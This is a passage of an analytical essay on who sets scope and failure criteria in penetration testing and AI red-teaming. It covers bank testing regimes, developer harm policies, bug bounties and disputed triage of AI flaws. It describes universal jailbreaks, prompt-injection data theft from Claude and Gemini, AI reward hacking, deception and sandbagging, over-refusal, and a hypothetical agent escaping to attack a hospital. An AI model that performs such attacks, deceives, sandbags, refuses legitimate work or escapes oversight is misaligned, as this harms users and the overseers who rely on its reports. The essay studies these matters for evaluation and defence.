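Mr.nasty, who described himself as an auditor and oversaw penetration tests at a large organisation, replied with examples. He had seen clients restrict testers to a single IP address and insist on a warning to the intrusion detection system before any testing. One client had forbidden him to connect to the network or touch a keyboard. He said he had talked his way in anyway, in front of the director and the chief of security, and left with a file of password data. The anecdote shows that an inventive tester can get round a bad scope, but a less inventive one would have had nothing to report,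 and the client would have received a clean result.

The most useful reply came from Omar Herrera (2006), who had done security assessments for financial audits at one of the big accounting firms. He wrote that it is a problem if either the client or the tester defines the scope, and a huge problem if there is no scope. In an audit, the financial auditor defines it, because the auditor knows which systems handle the transactions that matter. A tester may break into a machine that has no bearing on the accounts, while shared passwords or a missing audit trail can make the accounts unreliable without anyone breaking in. Herrera saw no point in publishing the scope, because shareholders couldn't interpret it and relied on the auditor's signature.

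The charge of fraud is wrong as a general claim, because a client who orders a small test and reads the report knows how small the test was and hasn't been deceived. But Arce's reasons only explain why a test should have a scope. He expressly left aside what the client discloses afterwards and to whom, which was half of the complaint.

Two of mr.nasty's premises hold up. The first is that a client who dictates the methods can steer a test towards a favourable result, which Herrera accepts when he objects to client-defined scopes. The second is that people who don't know a test's limits will trust a clean report too much. Herrera's answer to this works only where an auditor who knows the limits stands between the company and the public. His point about shareholders is weaker. The details may be technical, but people need no training to understand that a company let testers attack only one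 machine out of a thousand.

### Two testers in a courthouse

In 2019 a sheriff in Iowa disputed a client's right to authorise a penetration test, a right that everyone on the mailing list had assumed. Iowa's Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired the security firm Coalfire Labs to test its computer systems and buildings. Two Coalfire employees, Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, were to enter five sites covertly after hours. The rules of engagement allowed them to pick locks as long as they did no significant damage, according to Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*, a summary of an Ars Technica report.

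De Mercurio and Wynn (2026) give their account in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*. They got into every building, often with little effort. At one of them, a state trooper found them, checked their authorisation and let them carry on. At the Dallas County Courthouse, they found an unlocked door late at night, closed it, and then bypassed the lock to document the weakness. An alarm went off, and they kept testing while they waited for a response. Six officers arrived, checked their papers and told them they were free to go. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and had them jailed.

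Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that Leonard insisted he controlled the courthouse and only he could authorise such a test. Prosecutors charged the two testers with felony burglary, punishable by up to seven years in prison. They later reduced the charges to misdemeanours and then dropped them, though Leonard still maintained that the testers had broken the law. The testers sued the county and the sheriff. They settled for $600,000 on January 21, 2026, according to their lawyer in Diaz (2026), *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*.

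De Mercurio and Wynn believe the settlement confirms that their work was authorised. It favours them, but it isn't a ruling and doesn't decide who may authorise a break-in at a county courthouse. Diaz calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the Judicial Branch. He also criticises the Judicial Branch, which he says hired lawyers and distanced itself from the testers once they were in trouble.

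The standard precautions cover part of what went wrong. Under PTES, testers check who owns a computer before they attack it, and the same check on the courthouse might have revealed the sheriff's claim. Scarfone and colleagues recommend a signed form that testers can show to the police. De Mercurio and Wynn had papers, and the first six officers accepted them. But the Judicial Branch had wanted to keep the test secret from law enforcement, because a warning would have spoiled it, so the sheriff could not object in advance.

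The two testers say that Iowa sharply restricted this kind of testing after the dispute, and that officials ignored the weaknesses in their report. They now run a business that sells such tests, so they have a stake in saying so. If they are right, the dispute over permission reduced what the state could learn about the security of its own buildings.

### Bank tests that need a supervisor's approval

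European financial regulators have taken part of the decision about scope away from the client. Under TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming), testers attack the live systems of a bank or other financial firm with methods that criminals or hostile states would probably use. Only a small "control team" inside the firm knows about the test, and the staff who defend the network do not.

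The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) specifies who proposes the scope and who approves it. The responsible authority, such as a central bank, first notifies the firm and assigns a test manager. The firm then has six months to deliver a scope document, in which its control team selects the functions to test. The firm's management body should approve the document, and the authority then validates it. An earlier template, the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2020), already required agreement from the board and the authorities' cyber teams.

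The firm therefore still makes the first choice, but it can't leave something out without saying so. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025), the scope document must list every critical or important function, which means roughly any function whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. The firm must explain why it included or left out each one. Large firms may have too many functions for a single test, and the ECB suggests ten as a sensible maximum. A function in scope may still not be attacked, because the final scenarios depend on what an outside intelligence firm finds out about likely attackers.

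For each system in scope, the control team also sets at least one "flag", a goal for the testers, and describes what counts as reaching it. One of the ECB's examples concerns the gateway through which a bank sends messages over SWIFT, the international payments network. Testers reach that flag if they demonstrate a theft of funds by changing the receiving accounts.

TIBER-EU began as a voluntary scheme, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made such tests compulsory for important financial firms. Significant banks must undergo one at least every three years, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and follows TIBER-EU closely. Here too the firm selects the functions, and the authority should validate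 decisions that could affect the test's effectiveness or risk. The firm should consider how much each function matters to the whole financial sector, including the function's symbolic or political status, and not only to its own business.

The Commission also addresses some other limits that narrow an ordinary test. The attack phase should last at least 12 weeks. If testers get stuck, the control team can, with the authority's agreement, give them a "leg-up", such as a login to an internal network, so that a strong outer defence doesn't leave them without time to test the inside. The firm still hires the testers. Significant banks must always use outside testers, while other firms may use their own staff for two tests out of three.

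The UK has had a similar scheme, CBEST, since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024) describes it as led by regulators, who can request a test as part of normal supervision or after an incident. The firm's control group is responsible for making the scope representative of the firm's important business services, and for choosing the key systems and the actions testers will attempt. Regulators guide and oversee the work from planning to repairs, and normally receive the results unredacted.

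These schemes partly answer what remains of mr.nasty's complaint, because the supervisor who relies on the result also knows what the test left out. The public doesn't know, because firms and authorities keep the tests secret and refer to them by code names. The ECB says that a test does not end in a pass or a fail, so a bank shouldn't be able to advertise that it passed one.

### What carries over to AI

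Much of this applies to AI red-teaming. Chatbot testers also have too little time to try everything, and they need a scope for the reasons Arce gave. Boundaries between departments cause the same trouble. In one version of the case of the father and the paracetamol syrup, the fault lay in the app, which stripped the unit from his message. If the team that trains the model pays for the test, this flaw is out of scope when judged by Zeltser's question of who would have to patch it. A company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model can't authorise attacks on that firm's servers, just as a client can't give permission on behalf of its cloud provider.

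The argument that scope limits protect live systems is weaker for a chatbot that only writes text, since testers can question a copy of it without disturbing customers. The argument applies fully to AI agents that can send emails or move money.

The largest difference is in how people recognise a failure. In network security the owner's rules decide this too. NIST defines a security incident as a violation, or an imminent threat of violation, of security policies or standard practices. But most of those rules cover who may read, change or shut down what, and computers record those actions. If an outsider changes the account that receives a payment, the bank, the tester and the supervisor will all call it a compromise. Almost any flag also falls under confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data stay correct) or availability (systems keep running), so testers can classify an attack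 that nobody foresaw when writing the scope.

A chatbot can write something harmful without breaking any access rule. Suppose it writes a short story in which every nurse is a woman and every surgeon is a man. Two careful readers can have a log of exactly what it wrote and still disagree about whether it did anything wrong.

Some AI failures do work like flags. A chatbot that reveals another customer's address has breached confidentiality in the ordinary sense. A tester could also write a flag for the father's case, such as "the chatbot states a dose above the maximum for the child's weight", and a pharmacist could check it in a minute. But somebody has to think of that flag first, and for contested harms like the story about nurses, any flag precise enough to check will be rejected by some people.

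Security failures are not always clear-cut either. Herrera's break-in to an irrelevant machine is a real breach, but an auditor may ignore it. In Iowa, everyone agreed that two men had entered a courthouse at night but disagreed about whether the men had permission. Still, these disputes are about importance and authority, and in both cases the parties agree that someone got in.

TIBER-EU's rule that a firm must explain every omission is also hard to copy for general-purpose chatbots. A bank can list its critical functions because the law defines them and their number is limited, but nobody can list everything people will ask a chatbot or every way an answer might hurt someone. A developer could explain why it left out categories of harm it had considered, but it may never have considered the father's question about syrup.

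Williams's habit of reporting flaws outside the scope helps a penetration-testing client because the client can usually see that the flaws are real. An AI tester can also report a harmful answer that falls outside the scope, but the developer may accept that its model produced the answer and still deny that it was a failure. The developer can therefore influence the findings both by deciding where testers may look and by disputing what counts as a failure.

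## Harm as the developer defines it

Most large developers have a usage policy, which gives them a written definition of harm before testing starts. The policy sets rules for how customers may use the model and guides staff on what the model should decline to do. Its wording is too general for a grader to apply directly, so somebody has to turn it into categories of harm, then into test prompts and a grading guide.

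### From a rule to a grade

A policy might forbid customers to use a model to attack other people's computers. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers and public bodies, grades a model against such a rule. Scale divides the subject into eight kinds of attacker capability, from scouting a network to stealing data, and lists 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Its staff have written 1,849 prompts to cover them. They write the scoring rules before the test so that reviewers grade consistently.

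Graders rate the request before they read the answer, because a harmless answer makes a prompt look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. Then they rate the answer by what the user would still have to supply to do harm. A user who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while a user who gets working code only has to find a target. The two ratings together determine the severity. For example, writing a working scanner (a program that looks for weak points) is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target.

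None of this follows from the sentence in the policy, which doesn't specify how much working code is too much or how to grade three harmless-looking answers that add up to a tool. Scale counts them as a tool. People who fill such gaps can define harm too broadly, as Chu and colleagues did with their political prompts, or too narrowly, as a company can in its own grading guide.

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors which chatbot answers to treat as acceptable. Its rules allowed a chatbot to hold a romantic or sensual conversation with a child, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Reuters reported that Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages allowing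 such conversations, Meta removed them and said they were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

If Meta is right about that, the policy was sound and the grading guide misstated it. A grader who followed the guide would have passed a flirtatious answer to a 14-year-old, and anyone who checked the grader's work against the guide would have found no error. The document doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots talked to children like this, or whether its red team graded by these rules. But several departments had read and approved the standard, and Meta changed it only after a reporter called.

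### Whose sense of harm

Social media companies had to define harmful content long before AI companies did, and Gillespie and colleagues think AI companies are repeating their mistakes. Both use nearly the same categories, including graphic violence, hate speech, harassment, terrorism and self-harm. Many platforms first left the decisions to their own engineers and other employees, whose rule of thumb was "Feel bad? Take it down". Silicon Valley's engineers had little in common with most users around the world, and platforms that relied on them often underestimated the harms that women, ethnic minorities and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities faced.

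The essay quotes OpenAI's description of its early method, which was to start with a hypothesis about where the risk was highest, test there and adjust. That method depends heavily on who forms the hypothesis. Before it released GPT-4, OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts, but most of them came from cybersecurity or from "trust and safety", the work of moderating content on platforms. Employees who think their company's definition is wrong may also be unable to say so publicly without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

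Gillespie and colleagues argue by analogy and state that their essay is not based on a particular empirical study. They also concede that outsiders have had little chance to study commercial red teams, so nobody can list the harms these teams overlook. The analogy seems strongest for harms that some people recognise more easily than others. For example, an engineer in California may see nothing wrong with an answer that contains an ethnic slur from a country she has never visited. The analogy is weaker for nerve gas, which is dangerous whatever the engineer's background.

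### A government tester with the company's definition

An outside tester may also rely on the developer's definition of harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has its own specialists in biosecurity and in attacking AI systems, but on at least two occasions it has used material from OpenAI to decide what to look for.

In May 2025 the institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies", according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the institute resources that no ordinary attacker would have, including unreleased versions of the safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. It also shared its internal guidance on what counts as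 biological misuse.

The UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, single attack patterns that work on many different requests, and found several. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI triaged them and responded by changing the product, changing how it enforced its policy, or retraining the classifiers that detect misuse. OpenAI reports that the institute believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. The institute's own account describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary, and a tester in a voluntary collaboration can suggest a different definition of harm but can't impose one.

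In the other test, the institute attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It found a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden content across a set of malicious queries. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had provided the queries, so in the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, OpenAI supplied *D*, the attack goals. It apparently supplied *s* too, since it calls the content "violative", which normally means that the content breaks the company's policy.

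In both cases the institute broke the safeguards, so using OpenAI's definition of harm didn't prevent unfavorable findings. It may even have made them harder to dismiss, since OpenAI could hardly call an answer harmless when its own policy forbids it. If the institute had found no failures, that would have been much weaker evidence, because it would have shown that the safeguards enforce OpenAI's policy but not whether the policy forbids the right things. If the internal guidance classed some kind of laboratory advice as harmless, the testers could have obtained that advice repeatedly without having a finding to report. They could have objected to the guidance, and meetings about once a week gave them many chances to do so.

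A test OpenAI arranged that summer with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had less need for a policy because the testers were looking for ways to break in. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computers it was using and impersonated the agent's user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

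Readers of an outside evaluation need to know which kind of test it was. OpenAI recommends that reports describe the claim under test, the tasks, the exact system, the budget and the checks on validity. The list is sensible, but it omits who wrote the definition of a violation and who chose the prompts. OpenAI did briefly disclose who chose the prompts for GPT-5.5.

### How many deaths make a harm severe

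The frameworks that developers publish for the gravest risks set far higher thresholds than a usage policy does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised one that would combine safeguards for training and for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, still used the existing framework to classify the company's newest model.

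OpenAI also has a second, much lower threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published for regulators in May 2026, covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses in a single incident. OpenAI wrote it to comply with California's SB 53, a frontier AI transparency law, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In its announcement, the company calls the older framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

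A hypothetical incident shows how much the thresholds differ. A company uses an AI agent to test the company's own network. The agent escapes onto the internet and, unsupervised, attacks a hospital group's computers. The attack kills 200 patients and causes $2 billion in damage.

| Standard | Threshold | Does the incident reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No |
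| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | No fixed number of deaths or dollars | Probably, but someone has to judge |

California's list includes expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. The Code names four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The hospital attack fits both lists, but OpenAI's own thresholds are at least five times the attack's death toll and at least fifty times its damage.

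That gap matters less for this incident than it appears to in the table. OpenAI uses the definition of severe harm to choose which capabilities to track, then tests for those capabilities, not for a number of victims. In cybersecurity, one of the three areas it tracks, a model counts as "High" if it can carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, whether the attack would kill 200 people or 20,000. A red team that got a model to attack a simulated hospital this way would have something to report under all three standards.

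The threshold has more effect on harms outside the tracked areas. Suppose the 200 patients die over a year because a popular health chatbot keeps confusing pounds with kilograms, as it did with the father's question about paracetamol, and the damage again comes to $2 billion. OpenAI's framework would not cover this. Neither would California's definition, because the deaths come from many separate conversations and a dosing error isn't on the list. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk broadly enough to include some threats to public health, so a developer could decide the errors qualify, but they are not among the Code's four named risks. OpenAI explains that it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. That is reasonable, as long as nobody treats a good result under the framework as evidence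 about the lesser harms.

Size is also only one of five tests that a risk must pass before OpenAI tracks it. The harm must be plausible, and the capability behind it must be measurable. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that a framework like this applies only to specific dangers that somebody has already named and can measure. OpenAI's "research categories" partly address this objection. They include risks such as a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests. Neither the tracked categories nor the research categories clearly cover a slow harm that people could already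 do to each other in 2021.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed manipulation of public opinion from its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release. A year later OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its document for regulators, because the EU Code names it. OpenAI describes its approach there as exploratory and sets no tiers of risk for manipulation, though it does for cyberattacks and weapons, so a red team testing a model before release has no threshold to measure manipulation against. OpenAI believes that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. That may well be true of influence campaigns, which involve many accounts and unfold over months.

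Fortune also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The same test result could therefore block a release one month but not the next, if a competitor released a similar model in between.

### A prize for new flaws

In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes to people who could find flaws in gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models that anyone may download, modify and sell. It wanted only flaws that nobody had reported before. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, lists the kinds that OpenAI asked for:

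- reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task
- deception and hidden motives
- sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests, and awareness of being under test
- inappropriate use of tools, and leaking data
- manipulation of the model's written reasoning

Weedon, who used to run red-teaming at the games company Niantic, noticed that the challenge did not emphasise the usual complaints about chatbots, such as child sexual abuse material, harmful misinformation, and attachments to chatbots that end in tragedy. She also found it unclear which flaws OpenAI already knew about and whether it had fixed them. She argues that the listed flaws are ways for harm to come about, and that a contest about them doesn't settle who has to deal with the harm itself. That question is more pressing for a downloadable model, because OpenAI can't withdraw it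 or enforce safeguards on other people's copies.

She also considers it real progress that OpenAI opened the search to the public, and thinks the field is right to look beyond content moderation. Few members of the public would have listed sandbagging as a harm, so in this case OpenAI's criteria led testers to look for problems that users would probably have missed.

A sponsor also has good reason to pay only for new findings, but novelty is a poor guide to importance. An entrant who showed that a well-known flaw affected the models' answers in forty languages would have had little chance of a prize, however many people spoke those languages. Whether the contest neglected known harms depends on what OpenAI did about them elsewhere. Weedon wanted the company to publish a fuller report on which risks it prioritizes and whether findings lead to changes or only to paperwork.

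### Why developers want to write the criterion

The simplest reason is that testers have limited time. A red team that gave every complaint equal weight would fill its report with rude jokes, which are easy to produce, and might never do the week of expert work needed to find out whether a model can help with a pathogen. Feffer and colleagues similarly argued that academic research spends too much effort on outputs that some people would accept. A developer that sets priorities by the size of the possible harm follows their recommendation.

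Developers also know things that outsiders don't, such as what people ask their models and which safeguards have failed before, and they employ or hire specialists in the worst risks. This knowledge can make them stricter than the evidence requires. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" for biological risk without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, singled this out in *Risky Business* as a precaution that other developers should copy.

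Some criteria are dangerous to publish. An attacker could learn from a detailed guide to biological misuse which information the developer considers most valuable and which questions the safeguards will let through. The problem is worse for nuclear weapons because, as OpenAI points out, nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. These risks are a strong argument against publishing the whole guide but a weaker one against showing it to any outsiders, since OpenAI gave its guidance on biological misuse to the UK institute and still describes the collaboration as a success.

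A fixed definition also makes results comparable. If every tester uses a different one, nobody can tell whether this year's model is safer than last year's, and a company could get a better score by hiring a more lenient tester. Comparisons also depend on what kind of attacker the test assumes. OpenAI argues that a safeguard test should use the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could mount on a stated budget. A test with too little effort misses serious failures, while an unlimited budget makes a problem look more likely or worse than it is. The developer usually knows best what its monitoring would catch before an attacker spent that much.

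Finally, the right answer depends on the product. A writing assistant for crime novelists should describe a poisoning that a homework helper for ten-year-olds should not, and the company that builds the product is in a good position to say what it is for.

These arguments are strongest for weapons and large cyberattacks, where the expertise is rare and the details are dangerous, and weaker for contested harms. Deciding whether a chatbot should flirt with a teenager doesn't require a security clearance, and Meta's specialists were no better qualified to decide it than an ordinary parent. The argument from consistency also supports any definition that stays the same, whoever wrote it.

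### When refusing is the failure

All the criteria so far count only harmful answers, so a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score despite being useless. For example, two models might each receive 100 requests from attackers and 100 from network defenders. The first helps with two of the attackers' requests and refuses five of the defenders'. The second helps with none of the attackers' requests and refuses sixty of the defenders'. A test that counts only harm ranks the second model higher, because it helped with 0% of the attackers' requests and the first helped with 2%.

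Oathout and colleagues treat refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They think this matters most in cybersecurity, because defenders need the same tools as attackers and most people who ask a model for security help are developers, students or defenders. Security teams use port scanners, for example, to find and close openings in their networks. If a model refuses to explain how a port scanner works, the developer who asked loses help and the criminal goes to a more permissive model. One such model, which can be downloaded, gave violating answers to 44% of Scale's 1,849 prompts, according to an AI judge. Every closed model from a leading developer was under 16%, and the best two were under 1%. These rates cover only harmful answers and don't measure how many legitimate questions the best two would have refused.

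Scale measures this by writing four versions of a request on the same topic and checking that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A model fails if it refuses all four or answers all four. Developers have a commercial reason to welcome this test, since customers leave products that won't help them. Scale shares that interest because it sells its services to developers, but the argument for the test doesn't depend on it.

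Oathout and colleagues believe that refusing by default does little harm in most other areas, because the people who ask for dangerous detail mostly shouldn't have it. Medicine is an exception, because a nurse needs to know at what dose a drug becomes toxic, and so does a parent whose child has just swallowed a bottle of it. A chatbot that declined to discuss children's doses at all would serve the father with the feverish daughter badly, since he might guess the dose instead of ringing a pharmacist.

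A criterion for wrongful refusals also requires a definition of a legitimate request, and Scale's graders can judge that only from the conversation. They ignore a user's claim to be a penetration tester, because attackers make the same claim, and they count it as a failure if the model describes a method of attack to someone who has named a victim. The same rule would probably apply to a real penetration tester who names a client's server and has signed authorization to test it.

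## How a reported problem is accepted or rejected as a failure

In triage, an employee of the company that receives a report applies the failure criterion again to decide whether the company agrees with the tester that the behaviour is a failure. Much of the public evidence on this step comes from bug bounties, in which companies offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. The companies' published rules state which reports they will reject.

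### From inbox to publication

The employee first decides whether the report is valid, usually by reproducing the problem and checking that it is within the programme's scope. Problems with chatbots are harder to reproduce because their answers vary. When OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, it required that a prompt injection against a user's AI agent work at least 50% of the time. This rule keeps engineers from spending time on flukes, but it also excludes an attack that would steal from 30% of the people it targets.

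The next step is to rate the problem's severity, and Microsoft publishes a table for rating flaws in AI systems. If a hijacked assistant leaks another user's data, the flaw is "Critical" when the victim doesn't have to do anything and "Important" when the victim has to click on something. Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of harmful content and decides only whether it is in scope for investigation. Its list of content problems includes both swearing and the encouragement of self-harm, without ranking them.

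The employee also checks whether the company already knows about the problem. Under the bounty rules Anthropic published in May 2026, only the first report of a flaw earns a reward, and flaws with the same underlying cause share one reward. Anthropic also warned that it was working on a broad fix for bypasses of the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, and would probably close new reports of such bypasses as duplicates. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* similarly excludes patterns that Microsoft is already trying to fix. Companies have no reason to pay twice for the same information, but a duplicate can describe a real failure, so the number of rewards doesn't tell outsiders how many valid reports a company received.

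If the company accepts the report, it can patch the code, retrain the model, or leave the system alone and change the documentation. Anthropic offers $100, at its discretion, for reports that lead it to describe a security risk in its documentation.

The last decision is when researchers can disclose a flaw. Anthropic supports their right to publish, but asks them not to reveal that a flaw exists until it gives written confirmation. The delay gives the company time to protect customers. Anthropic also decides at its "sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists, and Microsoft reserves the right to reject submissions at its own "sole discretion".

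Triage teams also have more reports to read. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that AI tools had caused a surge in vulnerability reports, and that the Internet Bug Bounty programme had stopped accepting new ones. A team with too many reports has good reason to prefer exclusions it can apply without debating harm.

### What four companies pay for

Google opened a separate bounty programme for AI flaws in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the top reward is for attacks that change a victim's account or data, and jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues are out of scope. The exclusion of prompt injections is probably narrower than it sounds, since an injection used to steal data would seem to qualify because of the theft.

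Google argues that a bounty is the wrong format for content problems. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, want people to report these problems through the feedback tool inside each product, because it records the model version and context that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. That is a good reason to collect reports through the product, but it doesn't explain why Google couldn't also pay for the best ones.

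The other three companies draw similar lines:

| Company | Pays for | Normally excludes | Where excluded reports can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Changes to a victim's account or data, data theft, theft of model parameters | Jailbreaks, prompt injections, alignment issues | Feedback tool in the product |
| OpenAI (safety programme) | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account bans | Jailbreaks, and policy bypasses with no demonstrated harm | Private campaigns on certain harms, when one is running |
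| Microsoft (Copilot) | Security flaws rated Moderate or higher, from $250 to $30,000 | Harmful content, and prompt injections that affect only the attacker | Microsoft's reporting portal, under "AI derived harm" |
| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | An email address |

Suppose each of these companies had made the chatbot that gave the father a wrong dose of paracetamol. Google would direct him to the feedback tool and Anthropic to the email address. Microsoft's list of content problems covers false information only if someone created it to deceive, which nobody did here, but the list isn't exhaustive, so Microsoft might investigate anyway. His best chance of a reward is with OpenAI, which may pay for other flaws if they open a direct path to user harm and have a discrete fix. If the app had dropped the unit from a message, there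 would be such a fix. If the model itself sometimes confused pounds with kilograms, it would need retraining, and the report would probably fail.

A company that excludes a behaviour from its bounty hasn't declared it acceptable, and Microsoft explicitly welcomes reports about safety and societal harm. But researchers who depend on bounties for their income will look for flaws that qualify for one.

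OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks that target harms the companies have chosen. OpenAI runs a private programme for biological risks and in 2026 doubled its top reward to $50,000. To earn it, a researcher needs a universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's "predefined biosafety challenge". Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced an invite-only programme, kept small so that staff could respond to submissions quickly.

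Several companies also discount whatever an attacker could do without the model. Google (2023) ruled out harm that was already possible with other tools, such as a harmful answer that anyone could find online. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that produce only rude language or information easy to find with a search engine. This exclusion is sensible when the person asking is the danger, because a poisoner gains little from a chatbot that repeats what is in a library book. It doesn't help to judge the father's case, because the wrong dose would hurt his daughter just as much if the same mistake also appeared on a website.

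### Three disputed verdicts

On October 25, 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to Anthropic that an attacker could trick Claude into sending a user's private data to the attacker's own account. According to his write-up, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. He wrote there that it was also a security vulnerability. After he published, Anthropic told him that such flaws were in scope, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* quotes the explanation he passed on, that there had been a "process hiccup".

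Anthropic was right to reverse its first answer, because Rehberger's attack stole data, which security teams have always counted as a breach. The first answer did have some basis. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that Claude could leak data when connected to the network, and had advised users to watch it and stop it if it did anything unexpected. The attack also resembles a jailbreak because it works by manipulating the model. At a workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Ilona Cohen of the bounty platform HackerOne had suggested defining AI security as protecting AI systems from the outside world, and AI safety as protecting the outside world from AI. Rehberger's attack fits both definitions, because an outsider manipulates the system and the system then harms its user.

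In a second dispute that year, the company did not back down. FireTail, a security firm, found that it could hide instructions to Google's Gemini in characters that people can't see. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reply that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". In other words, Google saw the attack as a way to trick a person, which a determined fraudster could do by other means.

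FireTail answered that an assistant with access to someone's email turns ordinary phishing into an "autonomous data extraction tool". Its chief executive, Jeremy Snider, argued that removing a route for social engineering does make users safer, according to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*. FireTail also found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude blocked the attack, while DeepSeek and Grok did not. The three rivals' success shows that a defence was practical, but not that the gap was a security bug, since companies also defend against things they wouldn't pay a bounty for. Google and FireTail agreed on what Gemini did but disagreed about whether the harm came from a flaw in the software or from a person being fooled.

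The third dispute was with a government, over severity. On June 12, 2026, the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

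After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, and complained that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious one is. It also opened a HackerOne programme for reports of such jailbreaks. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores on four questions:

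- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find the technique

They may then raise the resulting level but not lower it. If the answer to the first question is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could, it would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, even though the model would do exactly the same thing, because every scanner detects the flaw.

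A shared scale would at least show where two parties disagree, and the rule against lowering a score limits the developer's discretion. But officials who think any bypass of a safeguard is a breach will not accept a score of zero, for the same reasons some researchers count compliance as failure. Somebody also has to decide what attackers' existing tools can do, and a developer that wants its model back on sale has an interest in the answer.

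### Judging OLMo by its own description

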